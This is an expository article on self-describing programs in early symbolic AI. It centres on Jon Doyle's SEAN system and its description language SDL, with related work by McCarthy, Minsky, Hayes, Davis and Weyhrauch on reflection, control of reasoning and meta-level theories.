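# Programs That Describe Their Own Beliefs, Goals and Skills in Early Symbolic AI

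## What is a self-describing program?

A self-describing program is a computer program that stores descriptions of parts of itself as data and can read and reason with them. The descriptions may cover its procedures, stored facts, current goals or the steps it has already taken. Around 1980, several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) designed such programs. The fullest design was SEAN, which Jon Doyle, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented in *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980). SEAN describes its concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions and skills in one language and consults these descriptions when it decides and acts. Doyle's main aim was to let a program direct its own reasoning by reasoning about it.

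Words such as "belief" and "desire" are technical terms here. In SEAN, a belief is a data structure that the program treats in a particular way. Doyle took no side on whether a program can have a psychology, and did not claim that human minds work the way SEAN does.

### Knowledge as sentences

SEAN belongs to symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores what it knows as sentences or other explicit structures, and uses rules of inference to derive new sentences from the stored ones. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that chooses a strategy by formally proving, from sentences it holds, that the strategy will reach the goal, and then acts on it. McCarthy later called the branch of AI that uses logic for this purpose "logical AI". In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy (2000) defined it as AI in which logical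 sentences represent the agent's world, its goals and its present situation.

The formal language in which a program states what it knows is its representation language. Many designs start from first-order logic, also known as the first-order predicate calculus. This logic has constants, which name individual things; predicates, which stand for properties and relations; and functions, such as "the successor of". Connectives ("and", "or", "not", "if … then") join sentences together, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") make general statements. One of Doyle's examples is

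∀x [HORSE(x) → MAMMAL(x)]

which means that every horse is a mammal. Given the further sentence HORSE(Dobbin), a program can derive MAMMAL(Dobbin) by a rule that depends only on the shape of the two sentences. The logic is "first-order" because its variables range over individuals, such as horses or numbers. If a program is to state something about a sentence, it has to treat the sentence as one more individual and give it a name.

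### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes. Each attitude consists of a stance towards some state of affairs, which is called its content. Doyle split "I want to eat some food" into the stance "I want" and the content "I eat some food", and wrote it as I-Want(I eat some food).

The split lets a program hold several attitudes toward the same content. Suppose a program has a concept, Raining, that describes rain falling now, and makes three copies of it, R1, R2 and R3. The statement BELIEF(R1) records a belief that it is raining, DESIRE(R2) a desire for rain, and INTENTION(R3) an intention to bring rain about. The program can hold the desire without the belief, and can keep its reasons for wanting rain separate from the reasons for the form of the concept.

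BELIEF(R1) is a statement about the description named R1. Representing attitudes this way therefore requires a language that can name its own expressions.

### Using an expression and naming it

The sentence "Snow is cold" uses the word "snow" to refer to snow, while "'Snow' has four letters" refers to the word itself. English marks the difference with quotation marks, and the programming language Lisp, which McCarthy and others developed in the late 1950s, has a similar device.

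Lisp needs the device because a Lisp program is itself a piece of Lisp data. Steele and Sussman (1978), in *The Art of the Interpreter*, give this definition as an example:

(DEFINE (SECOND X) (CAR (CDR X)))

The Lisp expression (DEFINE (SECOND X) (CAR (CDR X))) can be read as a program or as data. As a program, it defines a procedure that finds the second element of a list. CDR drops the first element, and CAR takes the first of what remains. As data, it is a list containing the symbol DEFINE, the list (SECOND X) and the list (CAR (CDR X)). Another procedure can take that list apart, change it or build a new one like it. Because expressions can be read both ways, programmers need a way to show which reading they mean. Inside a program, (LIST Y Z) is an instruction to make a list from the values of Y and Z. A programmer who means the expression itself has to write (QUOTE (LIST Y Z)).

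An interpreter is a program that carries out other programs by working through their text. A meta-circular interpreter is one written in the language that it interprets. Steele and Sussman's smallest example fits on about a page, and its core is a procedure called EVAL, which finds the value of an expression as follows:

- The value of a number is the number, and the value of a variable is whatever a table of current values gives for it.
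- For (QUOTE x), EVAL returns x as it stands.
- For a conditional, EVAL works through the tests in order and returns the value that goes with the first true one.
- Any other list is a call to a procedure. EVAL finds the values of the arguments and passes them to a companion procedure, APPLY. APPLY runs a built-in procedure directly. For a procedure that the user has defined, it pairs the variable names with the arguments and calls EVAL on the body.

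For (SECOND (QUOTE (A B))), the argument evaluates to the list (A B), APPLY pairs X with that list, and EVAL reduces (CAR (CDR X)) to B. EVAL and APPLY are themselves written in Lisp, so a programmer can use the interpreter to run a copy of itself that evaluates another expression. However, the interpreter's text does not fully specify the language. Steele and Sussman had to add in English that their Lisp evaluates all arguments before it applies a procedure, because the form of the definition does not determine this.

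### Code, statements and behaviour

It is easy to run together three different properties: containing one's own code, containing statements about oneself, and acting on those statements.

A program can contain a complete copy of its code without any statement of what the code is for or how well it works. Marvin Minsky pointed out in *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) that one can build a Turing machine (an idealised, very simple computer) that prints a full description of itself and also carries out any other computation one chooses. That description is a string of symbols, and the machine need not contain any statement like "this procedure is slow" or "this step exists to clear the table".

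Such statements may have no effect on what the program does. In the 1970s Brian Cantwell Smith, working at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, tried to describe the data structures of a representation language called KRL in KRL itself. According to Henry Thompson's foreword to Smith's *Computational Reflections*, the sketch helped the designers see where their language was irregular, and much of the next version grew out of it. Their plans for that version, which they never finished, went further and gave data about the system a part in running it.

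One can test for this stronger property by changing a program's description and seeing whether its behaviour changes. A meta-circular interpreter fails the test because editing the text it is interpreting does not change the running interpreter. Doyle admired these interpreters but noted that they "do not refer to their self-description to act". Smith used the name "reflection" for cases where the description and behaviour are linked, and later built 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp, around the idea. SEAN passes the test by design for its attitudes. Once it has overridden every reason for an intention, the intention no longer holds and SEAN stops pursuing it. The link between description and behaviour is looser for SEAN's primitives, the procedures it runs directly, because most of their inner steps never appear among its explicit intentions.

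### The Advice Taker

McCarthy (1958) proposed a program with the stronger property long before SEAN. *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, described a program called the Advice Taker. Earlier programs, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, also manipulated formal sentences, but their heuristics (the rules of thumb that guide a search) were written into the code. McCarthy wanted the heuristics to be expressed in the formal language too, so that a person could improve the program by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked. He contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned by adjusting numerical weights and could not discover an abstract principle of play.

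McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home) and at(airport, county), along with rules that one can walk around the home and drive around the county. The goal is want(at(I, airport)), where want is the stance and at(I, airport) is the content. The program deduces that walking from the desk leads to the car, that driving from home leads to the airport, and that doing both in sequence achieves the goal. It then deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)). Conclusions of this form are orders, which the program carries out.

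The program describes its own sentences to find the right premises among everything in its memory. The goal starts out alone on a "main list". An observation routine examines the list and produces statements about it, for instance that its only sentence has the form want(u(x)). The program uses these statements and a short list of standing orders to work out where to look for relevant facts.

McCarthy wrote that observation in English because no formalism for it existed yet, and the contents of the standing orders were also still missing. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, replying to McCarthy at the symposium, said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and attacked the premise that "at" is transitive. If "at" covers being right next to something, a chain of neighbours would place everything next to everything else. The objection to that premise is sound, but it doesn't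 address the larger idea of heuristics as sentences. Lisp was a practical by-product of the project. McCarthy and Minsky wrote in an MIT progress report that they were developing the language, which was designed for symbolic expressions, to program the Advice Taker.

### Minsky's models of models

Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* starts by defining an object A* as a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A. A person M answers questions about the world using an internal model, W*. Part of W* is M*, his model of himself, which he uses to answer ordinary questions such as how tall he is. To answer a broad question, such as what kind of thing he is, he needs a model of M*, which Minsky wrote as M**. Minsky had been revising the paper since about 1954 and still called it unfinished when it appeared.

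Minsky used this scheme to explain why people believe that mind and body are separate. M* has two loosely joined parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals and meanings. M** represents this division, so the person reports having a mind as well as a body. On this account, the report is evidence about the structure of the self-model but provides little evidence about what minds are made of. Minsky admitted that he could not yet explain in detail how a model and the model of that model fit together.

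Two of the essay's points bear directly on the design of programs. First, no machine can analyse exactly what it is doing at every moment, since it would never get past the first step, but with enough memory it can examine a recorded earlier state in full. Second, there is a trade-off between openness and speed. A beginner at the piano looks up the rules of notation for every note and can inspect each step before taking it. With practice, the pianist plays faster but is no longer aware of the rules, much as a programmer compiles a slow interpreted program into fast machine code.

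### Doyle's proposal of 1978

Doyle (1978) took the Advice Taker as the goal and the meta-circular interpreter as the starting point in *Reflexive Interpreters*, a thesis proposal submitted that June. A problem-solving program would have an interpreter written in its own language, which would give it what Doyle called static self-knowledge, an account of how it works in general. To know what it is doing at the moment, the program would also need a record of its current goals and actions, in a database it can use when it reasons.

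The interpreter repeatedly finds the applicable actions, chooses one and executes it. Each step can be simple or elaborate. For example, the interpreter may choose at random or use the whole problem solver to work out the choice. Advice can then refer to the solver's state. One of Doyle's sample rules, for when more than five options are open, is advice to reorganise the database so that it filters them better. The rule doesn't specify which option to take. Constant self-inspection would be far too slow, so Doyle also planned for the program to compile its frequently used plans into fast procedures.

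In this scheme, sentences had to be objects so that other sentences could mention them. Some logicians put sentences about sentences in a separate, higher language, and sentences about those in another language above it. Doyle preferred a single language because, he argued, knowledge stated at one level of a hierarchy is hard to reach from another, and translating between levels takes time. Useful rules also tend to mention both the solver and the outside problem.

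The proposal claimed that such an interpreter was already possible, and its concrete projects were mostly compilers. The thesis, two years later, put more emphasis on attitudes, the reasons for them and decision-making, and Doyle reported that the program had no complete working version. The thesis was also less directly influenced by the 1958 Advice Taker than it appears. Doyle labelled the thesis's chart of its ancestry "mythical". He wrote that the Advice Taker had reached him mainly through the work of his supervisor, Gerald Sussman, and that he was already "fumbling towards" the same problems when he discovered Minsky's ideas on reflection.

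### The parts of SEAN

The thesis opens with a diagram of the whole program. Its main parts are these:

| Part | What it is or does |
|---|---|
| Structured Description Language (SDL) | The language of all concepts and attitudes. It extends first-order logic with "theories", data structures that each join a language, a set of facts and a partial model, and that other theories can name. |
| Concepts | Theories that describe kinds of things, such as horses, adders or plans |
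| Beliefs, desires, intentions | Concepts together with a stance and the reasons for it |
| Reasons, or justifications | Records of the inference steps that support an attitude, open to defeat by further reasons |
| Reason Maintenance System (RMS) | Works out from the recorded reasons which attitudes currently hold |
| Procedures | The program's skills: primitives, which it runs directly, and plans, which break an intention into further desires and intentions |
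| Policies | Intentions about how to reason in decisions, which carry the program's values |
| Deliberation procedures | Collect options and the reasons for and against them, and settle on one |
| Interpreter | Examines the current state of mind and acts on it |
| Self-concept | The program's theory of itself |

Doyle's program, SEAN, refers to itself as ME, a theory that contains all its other theories, including those that describe its procedures. The concepts, reasons, beliefs, desires and intentions that hold at a given time make up its state of mind. The interpreter alternates between reflecting on that state and acting. To carry out an intention, it either runs a primitive or adopts the desires and intentions of a suitable plan, and it deliberates when it must choose between courses of action. It then adds to ME a statement of what it has done, which is available when it next reflects.

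## Why should a program reason about itself?

Doyle wanted programs to reason about themselves so that they could decide which inferences to draw. A fact carries little guidance about how to use it. From the rule

∀x [HUMAN(x) → HUMAN(mother-of(x))]

and the fact HUMAN(John), a program can derive that John's mother is human, then that her mother is human, and so on without end. Every step is valid. Logic determines which conclusions the program may draw, but not which ones are worth drawing. Doyle called the task of directing these choices the problem of control.

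Davis (1980) pointed out in *Meta-Rules* that limiting the number of steps is a poor remedy. If the program may use the rule only N times, it can never show that John's ancestor N + 1 generations back is human. The alternatives also multiply with more rules. If ten inferences are possible at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a million million of twelve. A computer ten times faster can look only one step further in the same time. Programs that relied on general theorem proving, the approach of Cordell Green's *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969), faced this difficulty. Doyle concluded from the early theorem provers that giving a simple interpreter facts alone would not work, because it also needed knowledge of how to use them.

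### The argument from adaptation

Doyle's thesis gives a general argument for self-description in seven propositions, which he first illustrated with a parable about an early farmer. The argument starts from the claim that the world keeps changing, so anything that is to survive must adapt. Doyle inferred that intelligent machines should adjust to new information and to new demands from their users. That is reasonable for a general assistant, but less so for a program with one fixed job. A programmer can instead adapt the program, as usually happened in 1970s AI. The argument must therefore also assume that the program should change without a programmer's help.

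The next proposition is that an agent adapts by changing either its surroundings or itself. This is nearly true by definition, but a program can change itself without describing itself, as Samuel's checkers program did when it adjusted its weights.

The main argument for self-description is that acting effectively requires thinking about what to do, including thinking about one's own thinking. In the parable, the farmer planning a hut considers which clays he knows, where to find them and how to carry them before asking where to build. The best site turns out to be on a flood plain, where a thatched hut makes more sense than an adobe one, so his work on clay was wasted. He should have considered the site first. Inferences take time, as other actions do, so planning them can be worthwhile, but only when the planning takes less time than the wasted inferences would have taken. Doyle's wording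 allows for this, since he asked machines to consider such decisions explicitly "when necessary".

Doyle then claimed that choosing among possible actions is the hardest part of this thinking, and that it is hard because the reasons are of different kinds. When the farmer divides his land among his children, he has to consider fairness, his promises and defence against invaders. Whether choice is the main difficulty depends on the problem, since some programs have few options at any point. But a program that does have to compare reasons of different kinds needs a record of them.

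Doyle argued that because a machine's abilities are limited, it cannot always control its surroundings, so it must be ready to change any aspect of itself or else accept some harm. He concluded that intelligent machines should be able to change all their facts and procedures, including the built-in ones. His premise supports the weaker conclusion that designers may not know in advance which part will need to change, but it does not follow that every part should be open to change. Doyle added that machines need initial values so that they do not "lightly change themselves into non-existence".

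### How PLANNER hid its control information

Doyle's second argument starts from the failures of existing programs, and most of his examples involve PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT. PLANNER treats a statement such as "A implies B" as an instruction as well as a fact (Murdock 1997, summarizing Hewitt's first paper on the language). It can use the instruction forwards, by adding B to the database whenever A appears there, or backwards, by trying to establish A whenever B is the goal. The programmer has to choose the direction when writing the rule.

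Programmers implemented only a subset of the language, which *Micro Planner Alternate Reference Manual* (Baumgart, 1972) describes in terms of its memory and its use of backtracking. When several rules match a goal, the interpreter tries one of them. If that rule fails, the interpreter returns to the most recent choice, undoes what followed and tries another option. An early mistake can therefore waste a lot of computation, because the interpreter works through the later choices before it returns to the early one. Doyle noted in a 1976 working paper that programmers could hardly avoid backtracking.

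The PLANNER interpreter keeps its current goals and untried options on a control stack. PLANNER statements cannot refer to this stack, so a program can reason about blocks or robots but not about the process that determines its next step. A programmer who wants to examine the stack has to write in Lisp, the underlying language. Doyle called this "the inaccessibility of control information".

PLANNER let the programmer attach a list of recommended rules to a goal. Davis observed that the list gives the order in which to try the rules but not the reason for that order. The first rule might be the fastest or the most likely to succeed. Neither the program nor a later programmer can determine which, or when the order should change.

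Doyle's example of a rule for "above" shows how this can stop a program altogether. The rule is that block x is above block y if some block z is below x and above y:

ABOVE(x, z) ∧ ABOVE(z, y) → ABOVE(x, y)

Suppose that blocks A and B stand apart on a table, and that a program uses the rule backwards to find out whether A is above B. The search runs as follows:

1. To show that A is above B, the program looks for a block C that is above B and below A.
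2. To show that C is below A, it looks for a block D that is above C and below A.
3. To show that D is below A, it looks for a further block between D and A, and so on.

There are no such blocks, but the program never reaches that conclusion because each subgoal produces another. The rule is true and would do no harm in a set of logical statements, but adding it to a PLANNER program can prevent the program from finishing. A person would advise the program not to use the rule on isolated blocks, but PLANNER offers no way to add this advice, which is about a rule rather than about blocks.

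A programmer could fix this example by rewriting the rule so that x is above y if x rests directly on y, or if x rests on some z that is above y. The search then follows the blocks downwards from A and stops at the table. However, this leaves the work to the programmer, and Doyle wanted a program that could take the advice. His solution was to record the inferences so that the program could look for loops in the record. He reported that AMORD, a reasoning system he had helped to build, avoided such failures this way. *Explicit Control of Reasoning* (de Kleer, Doyle and colleagues, 1977) had proposed the underlying idea of representing the problem solver's control structure explicitly so that a program could reason about it.

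A program cannot always decide when to stop from a record of its inferences alone. In the example of John's ancestors, each step yields a new conclusion, and the goal may require a very long derivation, so the program also needs some knowledge of the goal.

### Purposes, explanations and mistakes

In another of Doyle's examples, a robot sets out to rob a bank and trips over a pot of gold on the way. A robot programmed in PLANNER would still rob the bank, because that is the next step of its plan and the program cannot examine why the step is there. If the program had recorded that the robbery was a means of getting money, it could have detected that the step no longer had a purpose.

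A simpler way to prevent this robbery would be to have a fixed interpreter check before each step whether the main goal already holds. But that check would not show whether the robot became rich by design or by accident, which Doyle thought programs needed to know in order to learn from experience. A program that cannot identify the aim of an action cannot judge whether the action succeeded, and it might conclude that walking towards banks is a good way to find gold.

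A program without access to its control information also has trouble explaining itself. Doyle saw this as a social as well as a technical problem, because false entries in computer records were already damaging people's credit ratings and job prospects. He wanted programs to keep enough history for people to trace an error to a bad input or a faulty procedure.

Some programs of the time could already explain their reasoning. Davis's TEIRESIAS, which worked with the medical program MYCIN, could answer the questions "WHY" and "HOW" by displaying the rules in use. In one of his examples, a program that recommends shares asks about the recent trend of an economic index. When the user types "WHY", the program displays the rule behind its question: if the index has been rising steadily, then rules that mention a coming recession are probably not useful. This rule is about other rules, so the program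 is explaining a choice about how to reason. The example supports Doyle's diagnosis, because the program can give this explanation only if it stores its control information in a form it can read.

The same lack of records limits how much a program can help repair itself. A program that records how it reached its beliefs can trace a contradiction among them back to the assumptions responsible and give one of them up. PLANNER's control stack held only enough information to identify the last procedure run as a possible source, so the designer had to find the real one.

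Doyle called a program's inability to represent that it might be wrong "hubris". PLANNER had an operation called THNOT, which succeeded when the program failed to prove something. A programmer could use it to make assumptions, such as that a road is open unless the program can prove it is closed. If news of a closure arrives later, the program should withdraw the assumption and everything it concluded from it. PLANNER could not do this correctly because it kept no record of which conclusions depended on an earlier THNOT.

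### Values and MYCIN's weights

Doyle also objected to programs that settle every decision by combining numbers. His main target was MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford to advise doctors on infections. Its rules carry numerical weights, and the program combines the weights of the rules that apply. Doyle argued that this leaves no room for context, and he took a counterexample from Rubin's 1975 work on medical diagnosis. It involves two symptoms, two diseases and a condition that links them:

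- Facial edema (swelling of the face) and ascites (fluid in the abdomen) are each evidence of sodium retention.
- Sodium retention is evidence of cirrhosis, a liver disease, and also of acute glomerulonephritis, a kidney disease.
- However, facial edema is evidence against cirrhosis, and ascites is evidence against acute glomerulonephritis.

Suppose that facial edema supports sodium retention with a weight of 0.6, and that sodium retention supports cirrhosis with a weight of 0.5. MYCIN's method multiplies the weights along the chain, so facial edema adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in favour of cirrhosis, even though facial edema should count against cirrhosis. A rule writer could add another rule with a negative weight. The total might then be right, but only if the new weight is large enough to cancel an inference that the program should not have made.

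The cirrhosis example is a good objection to fixed weights that ignore context, but not to numbers in general. In probability theory, sodium retention alone can make cirrhosis more likely, while sodium retention with facial edema makes it less likely. A program with the right conditional probabilities would handle the case correctly, though someone would have to supply them.

Doyle's deeper objection was that different values have no common unit of measurement. A car designer, for example, has to consider cost, reliability, pollution and elegance. Doyle called this the "fragmentation of values", following the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A program that puts all its reasons on one scale makes hidden and often indefensible judgements about how they compare, which Doyle called "chauvinism". He answered the objection that a program must eventually choose, and that its choices will amount to some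 ranking, by saying that it can compare reasons case by case and leave some comparisons open. He did not object to a program choosing to adopt a universal scale, as long as its decision procedure did not force it to.

Davis's system also used MYCIN's weights for control. One rule might favour trying a certain group of rules first with a weight of 0.6, while another opposed it with a weight of 0.4, and the program would combine the two weights. Davis acknowledged that it was unclear whether numbers could settle every such disagreement.

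### Hayes's proposal

Doyle credited Patrick Hayes with the idea of controlling reasoning by reasoning about control, which Hayes first suggested in 1973 while working out how computation relates to deduction. Kowalski (1979) also credited Hayes with first proposing that computation is controlled deduction. On this view, a program has a logical part, which determines what follows from what, and a control part, which determines which inferences the computer makes and when. Once the control part has its own language, a program can reason about control too.

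Hayes planned a theorem prover called GOLUX along these lines. Its control language was to include operations for discarding and ordering possible inferences. Hayes said in a 1977 lecture that GOLUX was still unimplemented, and Davis wrote in 1980 that it had apparently never reached an effective implementation. It therefore provides no evidence of how well the idea works in practice.

Davis's TEIRESIAS came closer to a test. It retrieves the rules that bear on the current goal, uses "meta-rules" (rules about rules) to remove or reorder some of them, and runs those that remain. It reasons with meta-rules using the same inference mechanism that it applies to medicine. However, Davis wrote only about a dozen meta-rules, because MYCIN was still small enough to try every relevant rule. He conceded that the mechanism was somewhat like "a solution looking for a problem".

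### When is a fixed strategy enough?

The simplest objection to Doyle's approach, suggested by MYCIN's size, is that many programs do well enough with a fixed strategy. Davis thought that his own methods might not be worth using on a small problem with a stable set of rules, where a programmer can set the order by hand. Doyle accepted that simple methods are sometimes appropriate, and his program could choose them. He objected to building them in so that the program could never choose anything else.

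Doyle's main reason for having a program reason about itself was the way the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose that a blind search takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, while a program that reasons about its search takes 1,000n. The blind search is faster at size 10, with 1,024 steps against 10,000, but at size 20 it takes over a million steps against 20,000. Doyle was therefore willing to accept a large fixed overhead for keeping records. He aimed to bring growth down to a roughly linear rate by having the program reason about control, but he did not prove that this would work. It depends on the program having useful knowledge about which inferences to avoid.

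Davis had some evidence that knowledge can have this effect. A chess program by David Wilkins found moves that required looking up to 19 half-moves ahead, and it examined only 109 positions. Wilkins estimated that some of the best conventional programs would have to examine about 10¹⁴ to find the same move. However, the program could search this selectively because it planned with knowledge about chess, not because it had a description of its own reasoning.

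### Who controls the controller?

A program that has to reason about which inference to make may also have to reason about how to do that reasoning, and so on without end. In his 1978 proposal, Doyle recognised this danger. He rejected giving bare facts to an "intelligent interpreter", because someone would still have to explain how the interpreter worked, and preferred a simple interpreter guided by explicit knowledge.

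Doyle warned in the thesis that a program will eventually fall back on blind search if its designer builds in a level that the program can never examine. Yet the program cannot examine every level before it acts. It can meet both constraints if every level is open to inspection but it inspects only a few at a time. SEAN limits the regress by leaving most steps to primitives.

McCarthy was still working on the problem in 1985. In a working note, *How to control reasoning* (1985), he wrote that nobody had yet found the right form for sentences that tell a theorem prover what to do. He tentatively proposed a metalanguage, a language for making statements about the sentences of another language. For the rule that allows a program to infer q from p and "p implies q", he wrote a control statement that amounts to

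∀p q s [db(p, s) ∧ db(p imp q, s) ∧ do(modus(p, q), s) → db(q, next(s))]

The variable s stands for a state of the reasoning process, and db(p, s) means that the sentence p is in the database in that state. The expression "p imp q" names the sentence "p implies q". The condition do(modus(p, q), s) holds when inferring q from these two sentences is appropriate in state s. If p and "p implies q" are both in the database in state s and the do condition holds, q is in the database in the next state. The ordinary logic is unchanged, and all the advice about control goes into the definition of "do".

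Ideally, only one inference would be appropriate in each state, so the program would not need to search. McCarthy saw that this is impossible for deductions within a metalanguage based on first-order logic, because the program can always join two known facts with "and". He hoped instead that the program could use the metalanguage to select a single inference at each step in the language it describes. The program would still have to work out which inference to select, and if that took a long search, it would face the same control problem in the metalanguage.

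## How can one language describe a program's concepts, beliefs, desires and intentions?

McCarthy could write a rule about when to draw an inference because his metalanguage had names for sentences and for states of the reasoning process. A program that reasons about all of itself also needs names for its concepts, its desires and the program as a whole. Doyle designed SEAN's description language, SDL, to supply these names.

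Doyle wanted a program to be able to treat a complicated description as a single thing and examine its details only when they matter, just as a person moving a table across a room thinks about the table and ignores its molecules. In one of his examples, a program has to produce a plan for cooking a spaghetti dinner for one. It already has a plan for cooking and refrigerating a vat of sauce, and another for heating some sauce and cooking spaghetti. It copies both plans, joins the copies, reduces the quantities and removes the steps of refrigerating and reheating. It then stores the result as a new plan, which it can copy in turn.

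### Theories as objects

In mathematical logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. An SDL theory is a data structure with three parts, T = ⟨L, S, F⟩:

- L is a language. It lists the constants, variables, predicates and functions that the theory uses, and the types of thing they apply to.
- S is a simulation structure, which is a partial model of the theory. It links some of the symbols in L to objects inside the computer.
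- F is a set of facts, the axioms and theorems that the theory contains so far.

Logicians interpret a language by giving a full model, which determines what every constant refers to and whether every sentence is true. A computer can't hold such a model for most subjects because, as Doyle noted, it contains no cows, real numbers or redness. But it does contain Lisp numbers and procedures, and a theory can link its symbols to them. These links are called attachments in SDL. In Doyle's theory ARITHMETIC, one attachment links the symbol "successor" to a Lisp procedure that adds 1, and another links the symbol 0 to the Lisp number 0.

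Attachments give the program a second way to reach a conclusion. ARITHMETIC includes these axioms for addition:

n + 0 = n

n + successor(m) = successor(n + m)

The program can use the axioms of ARITHMETIC to derive 2 + 2 = 4 in several steps, or it can run the Lisp addition procedure. Running the procedure is faster, but it relies on the procedure agreeing with the axioms. An attached procedure can also return answers that the axioms don't determine. For example, Doyle's procedure for "predecessor" returns 0 when its input is 0, although ARITHMETIC has no axiom about predecessors.

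A theory is a data structure in the computer, so a symbol in one theory can have another theory as its attachment. This lets the first theory refer to the second. Every new theory has a parent, the theory in which its name exists. Facts also have names, so even the theory ARITHMETIC refers to parts of itself. Each symbol, attachment and fact also has a record of the reasons for it, which the Reason Maintenance System (RMS) uses.

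### Copies with exceptions

SDL builds new theories mainly through virtual copies. Doyle took the term from Scott Fahlman, whose system NETL stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. The statement VC(T, P) means that theory T is a virtual copy of theory P. It lets the program infer each of P's statements in T as a separate assumption, so the program can cancel one and keep the rest.

Doyle's example starts with a theory called ADDER, which describes adders in general. It has three constants, A1, A2 and SUM, and an axiom named Plus:

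A1 + A2 = SUM

ADDER contains no particular numbers. To add 3 and 4, the program creates a new theory, T-1, with the axiom VC(T-1, ADDER), which gives T-1 the three constants and Plus. The program attaches 3 to A1 and 4 to A2 in T-1, and Plus then gives 7 as the value of SUM, leaving ADDER unchanged.

The next theory, DOUBLER, has a copy of ADDER as one of its parts and adds three axioms:

X = [A1 ADDER]

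[A1 ADDER] = [A2 ADDER]

2X = [SUM ADDER]

The expressions in square brackets are pathnames, so [A1 ADDER] means "the A1 of the part called ADDER", and 2X is just the name of the output. The second axiom makes the adder's two inputs equal, so an input of 3 gives 3 + 3 = 6. QUADRUPLER has two copies of DOUBLER as parts, D1 and D2, and an axiom that makes the output of D1 the input of D2, so an input of 3 becomes 6 and then 12.

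Suppose now that the program needs something that quadruples a number and then adds one. It could connect another adder to the output. To show how exceptions work, Doyle instead copied QUADRUPLER and changed one axiom inside the second doubler. The command

Cancel [PLUS ADDER D2 QUADRUPLER]

removes the inherited assumption, and a new axiom, A1 + A2 + 1 = SUM, takes its place in that adder. The result depends on which of the two doublers the program changes:

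| Theory | First doubler | Second doubler | Output for input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUADRUPLER | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 |
| Copy with the second doubler changed | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 | 13 |
| Copy with the first doubler changed | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 14 |

The copies are "virtual" because the program is supposed to save storage by inferring an inherited statement only when it needs it and discarding it afterwards. Doyle compared this to a bank that lends money it has borrowed from other banks. However, every version of SEAN that he ran stored every statement of every copy, because this was quicker to program. He also left out the procedures for retrieving information from the database.

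### Why implications are not enough

A simpler way to relate two concepts is to write an implication, such as "every horse is a mammal". Patrick Hayes and Nils Nilsson had each used such implications to translate structured descriptions into ordinary first-order logic. Doyle objected that they had treated two different relations as one. The implication is a statement about animals. A program that builds a description of horses by adding details to a description of mammals is relating two descriptions, and it can do so even when no implication holds.

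Doyle (1983), in *A Society of Mind*, a paper that generalised the design of his thesis, illustrated the difference with the cat family. Each species of cat may lack some property that all the other species have, so the species may share nothing beyond what they share with all mammals. If there are three such properties, P₁, P₂ and P₃, the strongest general statement about cats is

(P₂ ∧ P₃) ∨ (P₁ ∧ P₃) ∨ (P₁ ∧ P₂)

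With twenty properties, the statement has twenty alternatives of nineteen properties each. In SDL, the program describes one typical cat with all twenty properties, copies this description for each species and cancels one property in each copy.

Hayes and Nilsson also allowed default statements, which exceptions can override. Doyle replied that they could match SDL only by making every statement a separate default, including the implications that connect the concepts. This is a fair argument that SDL is more convenient, but it also implies that a logic with enough defaults could match it.

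Because statements can be cancelled so freely, a program cannot conclude from VC(T, ADDER) that T describes something that adds. In the example of the changed quadrupler, the program cancelled the one axiom that makes an adder an adder, and the result is still a virtual copy of ADDER. Fahlman had proposed marking each statement as default, normal or essential, so that a program would give up the weaker ones first. Doyle doubted that one fixed ranking would be useful in every context. He preferred separate policies for each subject, but he did not work them out. He also left open how a theory defines a class. ARITHMETIC has axioms that are true of natural numbers, but no statement that anything satisfying those axioms is a natural number.

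### FOL and its META theory

The three-part theory and the attachments come from FOL, Richard Weyhrauch's program at Stanford for constructing and checking proofs. Weyhrauch (1980) described it in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Mechanized Formal Reasoning*. Doyle worked out the details of SDL while trying to understand an earlier version of that paper, from 1978. SDL adds virtual copies and a record of the reasons for each statement.

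FOL includes a theory about other theories, called META. Its variables range over formulas, facts and variables, as ARITHMETIC's range over numbers. Attachments are especially useful in META because a formula, unlike a physical object, is a data structure in the computer. META's symbols can therefore refer to the actual formulas of another theory, and to Lisp procedures that take formulas apart and build new ones.

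Reflection principles connect the two levels. If a formula w is a theorem of some theory, META can contain the statement THEOREM("w"), and if META proves THEOREM("w"), FOL can add w to the theory. A proof can therefore start in one theory, continue in META and return to the first theory to finish.

Suppose a theory of arithmetic contains a fact named F, the equation n + 2 = 7. The program can prove n = 5 inside the theory. The axioms for addition turn n + 2 into successor(successor(n)), and 7 is successor(successor(5)). By another axiom, two numbers with the same successor are equal. The program applies this axiom twice to get n = 5. For n + 2000 = 2005, it would have to apply the axiom 2,000 times.

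A general statement in META avoids the long proof:

∀f ∀x [LINEAR(formula(f), x) → THEOREM(equation(x, solution(formula(f), x)))]

Here f stands for a fact of arithmetic and x for a variable. The statement means that if f is a linear equation in x, then the formula equating x with its solution is a theorem. The proof goes as follows:

1. The program moves to META, where F is an object with a name.
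2. The procedure attached to "formula" returns the formula "n + 2 = 7", and the procedure attached to LINEAR confirms that it is a linear equation in n.
3. The procedure attached to "solution" computes 5, and the procedure attached to "equation" builds the formula "n = 5".
4. From the general statement, the program concludes THEOREM("n = 5").
5. By reflection, it adds n = 5 to the theory of arithmetic.

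The same five steps solve n + 2000 = 2005. This method saves proof steps, but if the general statement is false or the procedure for solving equations contains an error, reflection can add a false equation to the theory of arithmetic. A program can reduce this risk by proving the general statement in META, but it still relies on the attached procedures.

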